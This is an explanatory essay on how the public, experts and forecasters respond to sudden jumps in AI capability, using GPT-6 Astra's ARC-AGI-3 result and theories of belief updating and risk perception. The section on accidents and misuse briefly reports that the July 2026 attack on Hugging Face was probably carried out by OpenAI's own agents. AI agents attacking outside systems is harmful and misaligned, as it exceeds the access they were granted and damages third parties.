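# How People Respond to Sudden Jumps in AI Capability, and How Surprise Affects Perceived Risk

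## Capability jumps, surprise and perceived risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have repeatedly reached milestones earlier than experts and the public expected. Researchers in psychology, forecasting, polling and economics study whether people then expect further advances sooner, whether they see more danger, and whether companies and governments prepare differently. The events are hard to compare because each one surprises some people but not others, and because an advance often comes in the same weeks as a product launch, an accident or a public warning.

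A recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built to test AI systems. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out by trial what each move does and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score on the Standard harness, a plain version of the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The foundation uses this harness to compare all companies' models on equal terms.

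People could draw very different conclusions from this result. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said at its launch that any rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his date for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Before launch, the foundation had also made a narrower guess that an AI system might need far more moves than a person even when it solved a game. Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels when run on a second harness, which let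 it keep its own reasoning between moves.

Other people had less to revise. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay from July, Alberto had extrapolated from a best score of 7.8% and projected that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, accepted reports of a genuine advance but denied that the score proved AGI. He also said he felt less confident about what new risks might come. People who had never heard of ARC-AGI-3 learned nothing that day unless they saw a headline about it.

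### Ability, access, accidents and warnings

A capability jump is a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is large compared with the preceding trend or with published forecasts. Astra's score is easily a jump compared with the scores from March. The definition specifies the best systems because most people use others. For example, ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model dated one week after Astra, at 3.26%.

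A jump in access, by contrast, happens when more people get to use a kind of system that already exists. The standard example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released as a free web page in November 2022. Developers had been building on GPT-3, an earlier model of the same family, since 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, described a fantasy game built on GPT-3 that players could get to discuss any topic. OpenAI had since trained its models to hold a conversation, so ChatGPT offered more than wider access. But for the millions who first used a language model that winter, the size of the shock depended mostly on how far removed they had been from the technology. Astra's wider release was also set to follow its score. OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations on the day of the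 score and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

An accident or misuse is a harm or near miss that involves an AI system. It doesn't require a new ability, since an old model with too much access to a company's computers can do damage. People still connect such incidents with new abilities. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, called Astra's strength at security tasks unsurprising "given the recent Hugging Face incident". In that incident, in July 2026, attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents.

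Finally, there are warnings by prominent people, such as a laboratory head's call for a slowdown. A warning may follow a capability jump or rest on a belief the speaker has held for years. The opening of Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports nearly all of these at once: the launch, the record scores, OpenAI's decision to drop the planned rollout of a successor over safety concerns, experts' warnings, and a joint call by AI executives to slow down.

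The interpretation of almost any later finding depends on this distinction. Suppose a pollster measures worry about AI in August 2026 and again in October, and finds it five points higher. The two polls alone cannot show what caused the rise. If the scores caused it, further advances should raise worry again, and public pressure on governments might roughly keep pace with the technology. If the accident caused it, pressure will come only after harm, however fast capability grows in the meantime. If the executives' warning caused it, later changes in worry would depend on who speaks next and whether people trust them. If people became worried because they tried the product, a powerful model that a company keeps to itself will not worry anyone outside the company.

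### Surprise depends on the forecast

Surprise is the gap between what a person expected and what happened. It depends on the person as much as on the event, so "a surprising model release" is an incomplete description unless we specify who was surprised.

Where someone has stated a probability beforehand, there is a simple measure called surprisal. If a person gave the event a probability p, then

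surprisal = −log₂(p)

and the unit is the bit. An event to which the person gave 50% carries 1 bit when it happens, the same as a coin that lands heads. An event at 3% carries about 5 bits, close to five heads in a row. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, had two small markets relevant to Astra. In June 2026, traders in *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that this would happen before 2027. Astra did it with a score of 62.7%, which amounts to just under 1 bit of surprise for anyone who held that view. In May, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16%, so a "yes" would be 2.6 bits of surprise, and more than 6.6 bits for one trader who put the chance below 1%. Whether Astra beat human scores depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, it stayed far below the human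 baseline of 100%. On the second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize wrote that the model surpassed the baseline in efficiency. The same model's results, released on the same day, could therefore bring anything from no surprise to a very large one, depending on the question a person had asked and how they settled it.

The question has to be fixed before the event. Nobody would have given more than a tiny probability to a result of exactly 62.7% on exactly 3 September, so its surprisal would be huge and meaningless. Surprisal also doesn't show whether a result was higher or lower than expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company was "puzzled" in July by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had done. A few weeks later, many people were surprised by a high result. Researchers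 have measured both kinds of surprise among experts by comparing dated forecasts with outcomes. Theories of belief differ on how far a person's beliefs should move after a given number of bits of surprisal.

### Steady trends and sudden scores

A smooth trend can still surprise someone who was not watching it. A quantity that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years. A person who last checked two years ago sees that whole increase at once, rather than the small increases they would have seen by checking every month.

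ARC-AGI-3 shows the same effect over a much shorter time. Scores were flat in spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 30.2% on 24 July, and Astra 62.7% in September. The last three gains grew in percentage points (about 6, 22 and 33) but shrank as multiples (about fivefold, fourfold and twofold). Someone who had followed the series since early July could call September's score the biggest step yet or a slight slowdown, while someone who had last looked in March would see a rise of more than a hundredfold. ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, also saw a sudden jump. It appeared in 2019, and AI systems did poorly on it for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on it,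 and 88% with more computing power.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early account of sudden jumps in AI capability. Its examples are GPT-3 and other models from 2020 to 2022, but the mechanism it describes still applies. As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve that they can calculate in advance. Its ability at a particular task can instead jump suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day, because any one task is a tiny part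 of everything a model can produce.

Some of that abruptness comes from how people score the models. If a model's accuracy per digit roughly doubles, from 43% to 93%, its accuracy on whole three-digit answers rises tenfold, from 8% to 80%. This assumes for simplicity that the model gets each digit right independently. The last two versions of GPT-3 also differ greatly in size, and without measurements between them the curve may look steeper than it is.

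ARC-AGI-3 has stronger effects of this kind built into its rules. For each level, the ARC Prize foundation divides the human number of moves by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves as people earns 25%. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so a model that needs six times as many earns nothing. Later levels count for more than early ones. A model's score could therefore stay near zero for months while the model got steadily better at working out the rules of these games, and then climb very fast. ARC Prize saw something like this. Once the newest models grasp how a game works, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do.

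Astra improved less on practical tasks than on the puzzle test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in speed was larger, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task and Sol 75. General rankings were inconsistent. Pixel Magazine reported that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points, while one from the research group Epoch AI put Astra clearly first. Even a computer-use test doesn't fully reflect office work, where reliability, cost and the time people need to reorganise their work all slow adoption.

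Some of the rise may also be specific to this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on a private set of puzzle games that Anthropic could not have seen. This is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but does not prove that it was.

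Sometimes a score jumps even though the model has not changed. OpenAI said in July that it had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning from move to move and one that summarised long histories. After Astra's launch, many news outlets compared its 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done so. Readers of those reports saw a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

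### What perceived risk is made of

Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Surveys also measure when people expect the harm, how much they worry about it, and which policies they support. Headlines tend to use "concern" for all five, but it helps to keep them separate.

A hypothetical school secretary answers the same survey in August and October 2026. In August she puts the chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million people at 10% by 2100 and 1% by 2036. She rates her worry at 3 out of 10 and already supports compulsory safety tests for new models. In September she reads about Astra and decides that everything will come sooner. In October her figure for 2100 is still 10%, because she sees no reason to think AI is ultimately more dangerous, but her figure for 2036 has risen to 6%. Her worry is still 3 because she seldom thinks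 about the subject, and she still supports the tests.

Only the timing she expects has changed. A pollster who asked about the next ten years would report that her perceived risk had risen sixfold, while one who asked about the century would report no change. Her views could also have changed in other ways. A frightening interview might raise her worry to 7 without changing any of her probabilities. An accident at a local hospital might turn her against AI in medicine without changing her view of disasters. Marcus changed in another way in September, when he said he was less sure which risks might come. His range of possibilities had widened, which a survey that asks for a single number would not record.

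### Who is compared, and how

Six groups recur in the evidence. The public mostly encounters AI through news and products. Practitioners are people who build, study or depend on AI in their work, such as researchers, programmers, mathematicians and security specialists, and many of them try a new model within days. Domain experts know the subject of the question, which may be AI itself or a field where AI could do harm, such as biology. Superforecasters were selected for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments; they are practised at giving probabilities but may know little about AI. Investors' expectations about technology show up in prices, but so do their beliefs about profits and interest rates. Officials' expectations show mainly in what they fund, require or forbid, often long after a capability jump.

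Researchers follow these groups over time with three main designs. In a panel, they survey the same people repeatedly, which can show that individuals changed their minds. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample the same question each time, which shows change in the population but may miss individual changes that cancel out. In an event study, they compare a measure, such as a bond yield or the tone of social media posts, just before and just after a dated event. The window has to be short enough to exclude other events. This is difficult with Astra because the score and the launch both came on 3 September, the same day that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model.

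## What theories of belief and risk predict

The standard rule for revising a belief in light of news is Bayes' rule. A person who follows it asks how likely the news was under each possibility she takes seriously, and shifts her belief towards those that made the news more likely.

Take an invented example. Maria gives 20% to a "fast progress" world and 80% to a "slow" one. A certain AI milestone has a 30% chance of arriving this year in the fast world and a 3% chance in the slow one. Its overall chance is therefore

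0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

If the milestone arrives, her new probability for the fast world is the share of that 8.4% which the fast world contributed:

0.06 / 0.084 ≈ 71%.

Maria can get the same answer faster by using odds. She started with odds of 1 to 4 for the fast world, and the milestone was ten times as likely there, so her odds are now 10 to 4.

Now a second milestone arrives, to which she had given a 3% chance in both worlds. It is more surprising than the first, at 5.1 bits against 3.6, but she stays at 71% because it was equally unlikely in both worlds. However surprising an event is, it should change her estimate only to the extent that it was more likely in one world than in the other. A benchmark score that triples because somebody changed two settings, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in July 2026, may be a similar case, surprising but about as likely in either world.

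If the year had ended without the first milestone, Maria should have lowered her estimate to about 15%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, 71% and 15% average to the 20% she began with, so she should expect no change on average before the year begins. Someone who is certain that next year's models will alarm her already has reason to be alarmed.

A milestone that changes Maria's timeline also changes her perceived risk only if she thinks the chance of disaster differs between the fast and slow worlds. Suppose she thinks the chance of an AI disaster by 2036 is 10% in the fast world and 1% in the slow one. The milestone then raises her overall estimate from 2.8% to 7.4%. If she thinks the chance is 5% in both, her overall estimate stays at 5%.

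Real disputes are mostly about the likelihoods and which possibilities to include. Yudkowsky (2017), a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave two examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Some people had thought that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used techniques that hardly carried over to anything else, so the main lesson was that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top players at the board game Go, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it as stronger evidence of progress towards AGI. He also noted a selection effect, in that the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Maria's example leaves out the possibility that the task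 was easy. If she included it, she would learn less about speed from the first milestone.

### How people depart from the rule

In the classic laboratory test, an experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. She picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each back, and gets eight reds and four blues. Most people put the chance that she has the mostly red bag at around 70%, but the correct answer is about 97%.

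Ward Edwards, a psychologist, named this pattern conservatism. He found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction and roughly in proportion to Bayes' rule, but not far enough. They need two to five observations to revise as much as Bayes' rule requires after one. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards wrote that people seem to understand each chip well enough but fail at combining them. If Maria were this conservative, the first milestone would raise her estimate from 20% to between 28% and 44%, instead of 71%.

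Economists have proposed a bias in the other direction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, built a model of lending in which people give too much weight to whichever outcomes the latest news has made more likely. They took the idea from the representativeness heuristic of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it seems. In the model, a person multiplies the correct probability of each outcome by a distortion,

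(probability after the news / probability without the news)^θ,

and rescales so that everything adds up to one. At θ = 0 she follows Bayes. At θ = 1 Maria would leap to 96%, because the fast world is what the milestone made her think of. The comparison with "no news" later catches up, and if nothing else happens she drifts back towards 71%. Hence the model's main prediction for credit markets, which is overreaction followed by a predictable reversal.

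In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) reported that individual professional forecasters of variables such as inflation and interest rates typically overreacted to news, while the average forecast underreacted. Both can happen if each forecaster sees different news, overreacts to it and does not react to the news she missed. The average forecast date for AGI could therefore move slowly while individual forecasts change sharply, and a poll that takes a new sample each time would show only the slow movement. In a 2022 review, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer argued for putting overreaction at the centre of macroeconomics. Frydman and Frydman object that Kahneman and Tversky explained their results with assumptions specific to each experiment, which does not justify a general law that people overreact.

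Part of the conflict may come down to the strength of the evidence. Already in Phillips and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, conservatism shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, pushed this much further. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. When a signal was right less than 60% of the time, people moved too far, and with the very weakest they acted as if it were twice as strong as it was. When it was right two thirds of the time or more, they moved too little. The curve that fitted best was

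perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76,

where S is the logarithm of how many times likelier the signal is in one state than in the other. Put Maria's milestone into that curve and she ends at about 57%. A minor model release, only 1.1 times as likely in the fast world, should raise her from 20% to 21.6%, and the curve has her at 22.5%.

To check this outside the laboratory, Augenblick and colleagues used a property of Bayes' rule. If a person follows the rule, the squared movement in her belief equals, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. (In Maria's case both come to 0.024.) If her beliefs move more than this, she is overreacting. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Prices reflect the beliefs and risk tolerance of whoever is trading at the margin, so this is indirect evidence about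 individuals. AGI is also a far-off outcome, and weak news about it arrives every week. By this account, people's forecasts of when it will arrive should move too much between major releases and too little after a release that is strong evidence.

Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they used to believe. In 1975 experiments, Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of obscure events, such as an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. When he asked them to estimate the probabilities as if they didn't know, they still rated the reported ending as more likely than other readers did, and they were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. In a companion study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union,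 then later tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened.

People can underestimate how surprised they were because they misremember their own forecasts. If a trader gave a milestone a 16% chance and later remembers giving it 40%, her surprise shrinks in memory from 2.6 bits to 1.3. She also loses the best reason to widen her next forecast, because she remembers the last one as fine. Researchers therefore learn rather little by asking people after a release whether they had expected it, and much more from a forecast dated before the release.

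### Dread, novelty and the spread of alarm

Some risks frighten people more than others that kill more. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised a decade of surveys in which people rated hazards on many characteristics. Across 81 hazards, these characteristics formed two clusters. The first, dread, covers harms that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second, unfamiliarity, covers harms that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to appear. Laypeople's ratings of overall risk correlated mainly with dread, while experts' ratings correlated with expected deaths per year.

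Slovic also wrote about the signal value of an event, meaning what people think it reveals about future harm. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm, because people already know roughly what the risks of trains are. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody outright but had enormous consequences for the industry, because the public took it as a sign that the technology was not under control.

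A capability jump harms nobody and is very unfamiliar. Slovic's account implies that it should raise perceived risk among people who take it as a sign that something worse is coming, and have little effect on those who see it as a better office tool. Dread of one thing can also increase fear of another. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* (2025) notes that fear of nuclear war contributed to an outsized fear of radioactivity, which held back nuclear power.

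"The Social Amplification of Risk," a 1988 paper by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others, follows an event through society in stages. First, something happens or somebody publishes a report. The volume of information about it, how dramatic that information is and how much people openly disagree all affect what follows. The information then reaches "amplification stations," which include scientists, journalists, campaigners, agencies and people talking to their friends. Each station selects part of the message, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes it on in a stronger or weaker form. People then act, for instance by complaining, avoiding a product or voting. Their actions have secondary effects such as lost sales, new rules or higher insurance costs. These effects can spread to other companies and technologies, where the process may begin again.

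Journalists amplified the news of GPT-6 Astra in this way when they compared its score with one its predecessor had got on different test software. Stations can also play down a risk, and Kasperson and his colleagues were just as interested in serious hazards that get little attention. Because the framework covers both cases, almost any outcome fits it after the fact, which makes it a good checklist for tracing what happened but a weak predictor.

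In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argue that people judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear, others think of it more easily and repeat it, which makes it easier still to think of. The fear spreads because people with little information adopt what others appear to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to stay in good standing. Activists and officials who understand this process can start it deliberately. Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, where in their view public fear went well beyond what the evidence supported and led to major federal legislation.

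A small event can set off a large cascade of public alarm. If theories of such cascades are right, a modest AI result with a memorable demonstration could alarm the public more than a much bigger advance that is hard to picture. Whether either caused alarm would depend a good deal on who spoke up in the first few days.

### Near and distant events

According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as why something matters, and about near events in concrete terms, such as how it would happen. An event can be distant in time, in place, socially, or because it is unlikely. In one of Trope and Liberman's early studies, students choosing an assignment for the distant future preferred an interesting, difficult one to a dull, easy one, but their preference shifted towards the easy one when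 they were choosing for the near future.

A capability jump that convinces someone that AGI is five years away instead of thirty should therefore change what she worries about. Losing her job or being fooled by a fake voice on the phone becomes vivid, but human extinction may not, because it is hard to picture in detail. Her total worry could rise or fall. Researchers have since tested whether the theory holds for AI in an experiment that varied the timeline.

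### Getting used to it

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline". Each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. The best measurement of how fast such a baseline moves comes from weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected all 2.18 billion Twitter posts with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016. They identified posts about weather by their vocabulary and counted them by county and week. They compared temperatures with the 1981 to 1990 average for the same place and time of year.

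People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. The researchers then examined how posting varied with each county's weather over the previous 15 years. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra posts the first time, but no extra posts after more than five consecutive years of such weeks. People's idea of normal seemed to be based on weather from two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Comment on hot and humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is based on fewer data.

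Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they no longer minded the weather by measuring the mood of all the posts that didn't mention it. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. The team also applied this moving baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century and found that, under a high-emissions scenario, about a quarter of future years would be cooler than people would by then expect.

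This suggests that if fewer people post on social media about each new AI model, they may still be worried even though they are no longer surprised. The five-year figure probably doesn't apply to AI, because a cold week in January is the same sort of event every year, while each AI model does things the last one could not. People who use AI daily also reset their expectations much faster than once a year. Twitter users don't represent the general public, and the number of posts doesn't directly measure what people believe.

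The fading may affect records less. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (2023) found that record days have a disproportionate effect on how people judge the heat. The same paper describes a review of 73 studies on whether experiencing weather changes beliefs about climate change. Some of the studies found an effect, but many found none, especially those with the designs best able to show cause. People may notice a record, in temperature or on a benchmark, without changing their view of the wider danger.

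### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known argument that capability jumps won't produce a sensible public response at all. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. With two actors in the room who had instructions to look unconcerned, only 10% did. Of eight groups of three real participants, five never reported it, even once they were coughing. The argument then has four premises:

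1. People in groups hold back from reacting to ambiguous danger because they are afraid of looking foolish, and they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger.
2. A fire alarm gets them moving because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. As evidence of fire it is weaker than smoke.
3. No event short of AGI itself will do this for AGI, because every earlier sign will be open to argument.
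4. People who put off acting until a clear sign comes will go on putting it off.

He concludes that anyone who would act on a clear sign should act on the unclear ones.

Most of the essay defends the third premise. Inventors have misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one. Outsiders will do worse because they judge by what they know themselves, while a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows. Researchers also won't notice their work getting easier, because they move on to harder problems as tools improve.

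Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of distant AGI rested on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cited a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the estimate was 121 years. He attributed the gap to a wish to give respectable answers. Commenters replied that the group asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, and may have given a later date for full automation to stay consistent.

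He drew the premise about delay from years of fundraising for his institute. People who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey, tentatively accepts the premise about embarrassment but disputes most of the rest of the argument. She calls the premise the "fear shame" hypothesis and treats it as a bias that slows people down but doesn't stop them from acting.

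Her longest objection is to the premise that alarms work by creating common knowledge. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and participants surrounded by calm actors still sat there. In another film, people waited through an alarm until somebody in a vest told them to go. She thinks alarms mostly help because they wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, or carry an authority's order to leave. She thinks they also give a nervous person a reason to leave besides her own nerves. Her evidence is loose, consisting of a few videos, news reports and a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms. But it is enough to show that an alarm doesn't automatically create common knowledge.

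Grace is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but she disputes the assumption that little can happen without one. She argues that societies acted on the ozone hole and the risks of recombinant DNA after small groups got worried, investigated and persuaded others, and she knows of no single moment that freed everyone to act. She thinks being able to say "Have you seen GPT-3?" already makes it easier to voice a concern. She therefore also rejects the conclusion that people should leap into action because no alarm is coming. If they had good reason to do little before, they still do, and they would do better to weigh the evidence as it arrives and correct for their tendency towards nonchalance. According to a reader's summary of *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace ultimately suspects that something broader than shame makes people less cautious when others are watching.

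She thinks a famous scientist saying that AI is dangerous is closer to a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a person has taken responsibility for the judgement and others can rely on it. If so, warnings would influence people more than capability jumps do. She also says that an official who writes a rule long before an emergency shows no fear by writing it, so rules set in advance avoid the embarrassment of seeming afraid. Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which developers have said they will add safeguards or stop, are rules of this kind.

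Events since 2017 partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including Go, the Turing test and driving a car, and notes that most people did not conclude AGI was imminent when machines achieved them. In September 2026 Marcus was still denying that Astra's score proved AGI, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles against alarm until the end, and that same month AI executives jointly called for a slowdown. Concern should rise in small steps across many releases if Grace is right, and stay about as muddled after each release as before if Yudkowsky is right.

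The embarrassment people felt in the smoke-filled room experiment also drives Kuran and Sunstein's cascades. People go along with what others seem to think, so they stay quiet while everyone looks calm and speak up once enough others do. Both theories can therefore hold in the same country in different months, but neither predicts how many people have to speak up before silence turns into a cascade.

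### Predictions for a capability jump

Except for Yudkowsky and Grace, these authors did not write about jumps in AI capability, so most of the table applies their theories to a new case.

| Theory | Direction | Size | Duration | Who is affected most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Earlier dates, if the jump was likelier under fast progress; more perceived risk only if fast progress seems more dangerous | Depends on the ratio of likelihoods | Lasts until new evidence arrives | People who gave fast progress a low but real chance |
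| Conservatism (Edwards) | Same as Bayes | Too small | Lasting; beliefs lag behind a run of jumps | People who have to combine many results |
| Weak and strong signals (Augenblick and colleagues) | Same as Bayes | Too large for minor releases, too small for major ones | Frequent swings between major releases | People with little practice at such judgements |
| Diagnostic expectations (Bordalo and colleagues) | Same as Bayes | Too large | Partly reverses when the news stops | Individuals more than the group average |
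| Hindsight bias (Fischhoff) | Remembered forecasts move towards the result | Surprise looks smaller than it was | Lasting | People who wrote no forecast down |
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | More perceived risk, if people see a sign of uncontrollable harm | Unrelated to harm so far | Not specified | Laypeople more than experts |
| Social amplification (Kasperson) | More or less, depending on who passes the news on | Can far exceed or fall short of the event | Long, through rules and lost sales | People who rely on others' reports |
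| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | More perceived risk, once a fear starts to spread | Large, even from a small trigger | Laws can outlast the fear | People with little information of their own |
| Construal level theory (Trope and Liberman) | Towards concrete harms; total worry may rise or fall | Not specified | As long as AGI seems near | People who had thought AGI was far off |
| Shifting baselines (Moore and colleagues) | More comment at first, then less | Shrinks with each similar jump | Years for weather; bad feeling can outlast comment | People new to such events |
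| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | Little change in readiness to act | Small for anything short of AGI | Until AGI | People outside the leading projects |
| Gradual escalation (Grace) | More concern and more action | Small steps | Adds up over many jumps | People already worried who need something to point to |

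## Forecasting records: how far experts were surprised and how they revised

Forecasts recorded before an event are safe from hindsight bias, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced an unusually rich set of them in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran the tournament from June to October. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, who made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions would have answers within a few years, and others covered periods as far ahead as 2100. The organisers also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

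By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, with the surprisal in brackets.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
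| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result surprised both groups the most. All four results came from the same rise in the ability of large language models, so a person who missed that trend would get all four wrong, and these shouldn't be counted as separate failures.

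The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

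Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend method.

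### Does a good record make someone an authority on danger?

The Institute checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks and found that they didn't. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the tournament, more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of AI risk. Suppose an official has two advisers. One had an excellent score and thinks an AI catastrophe this century is very unlikely, while the other had a middling score and puts the chance at one in ten. This evidence gives the official no reason to prefer the first adviser's view of the danger. It also gives her no reason to dismiss that view because he gave the Olympiad gold a 2% chance.

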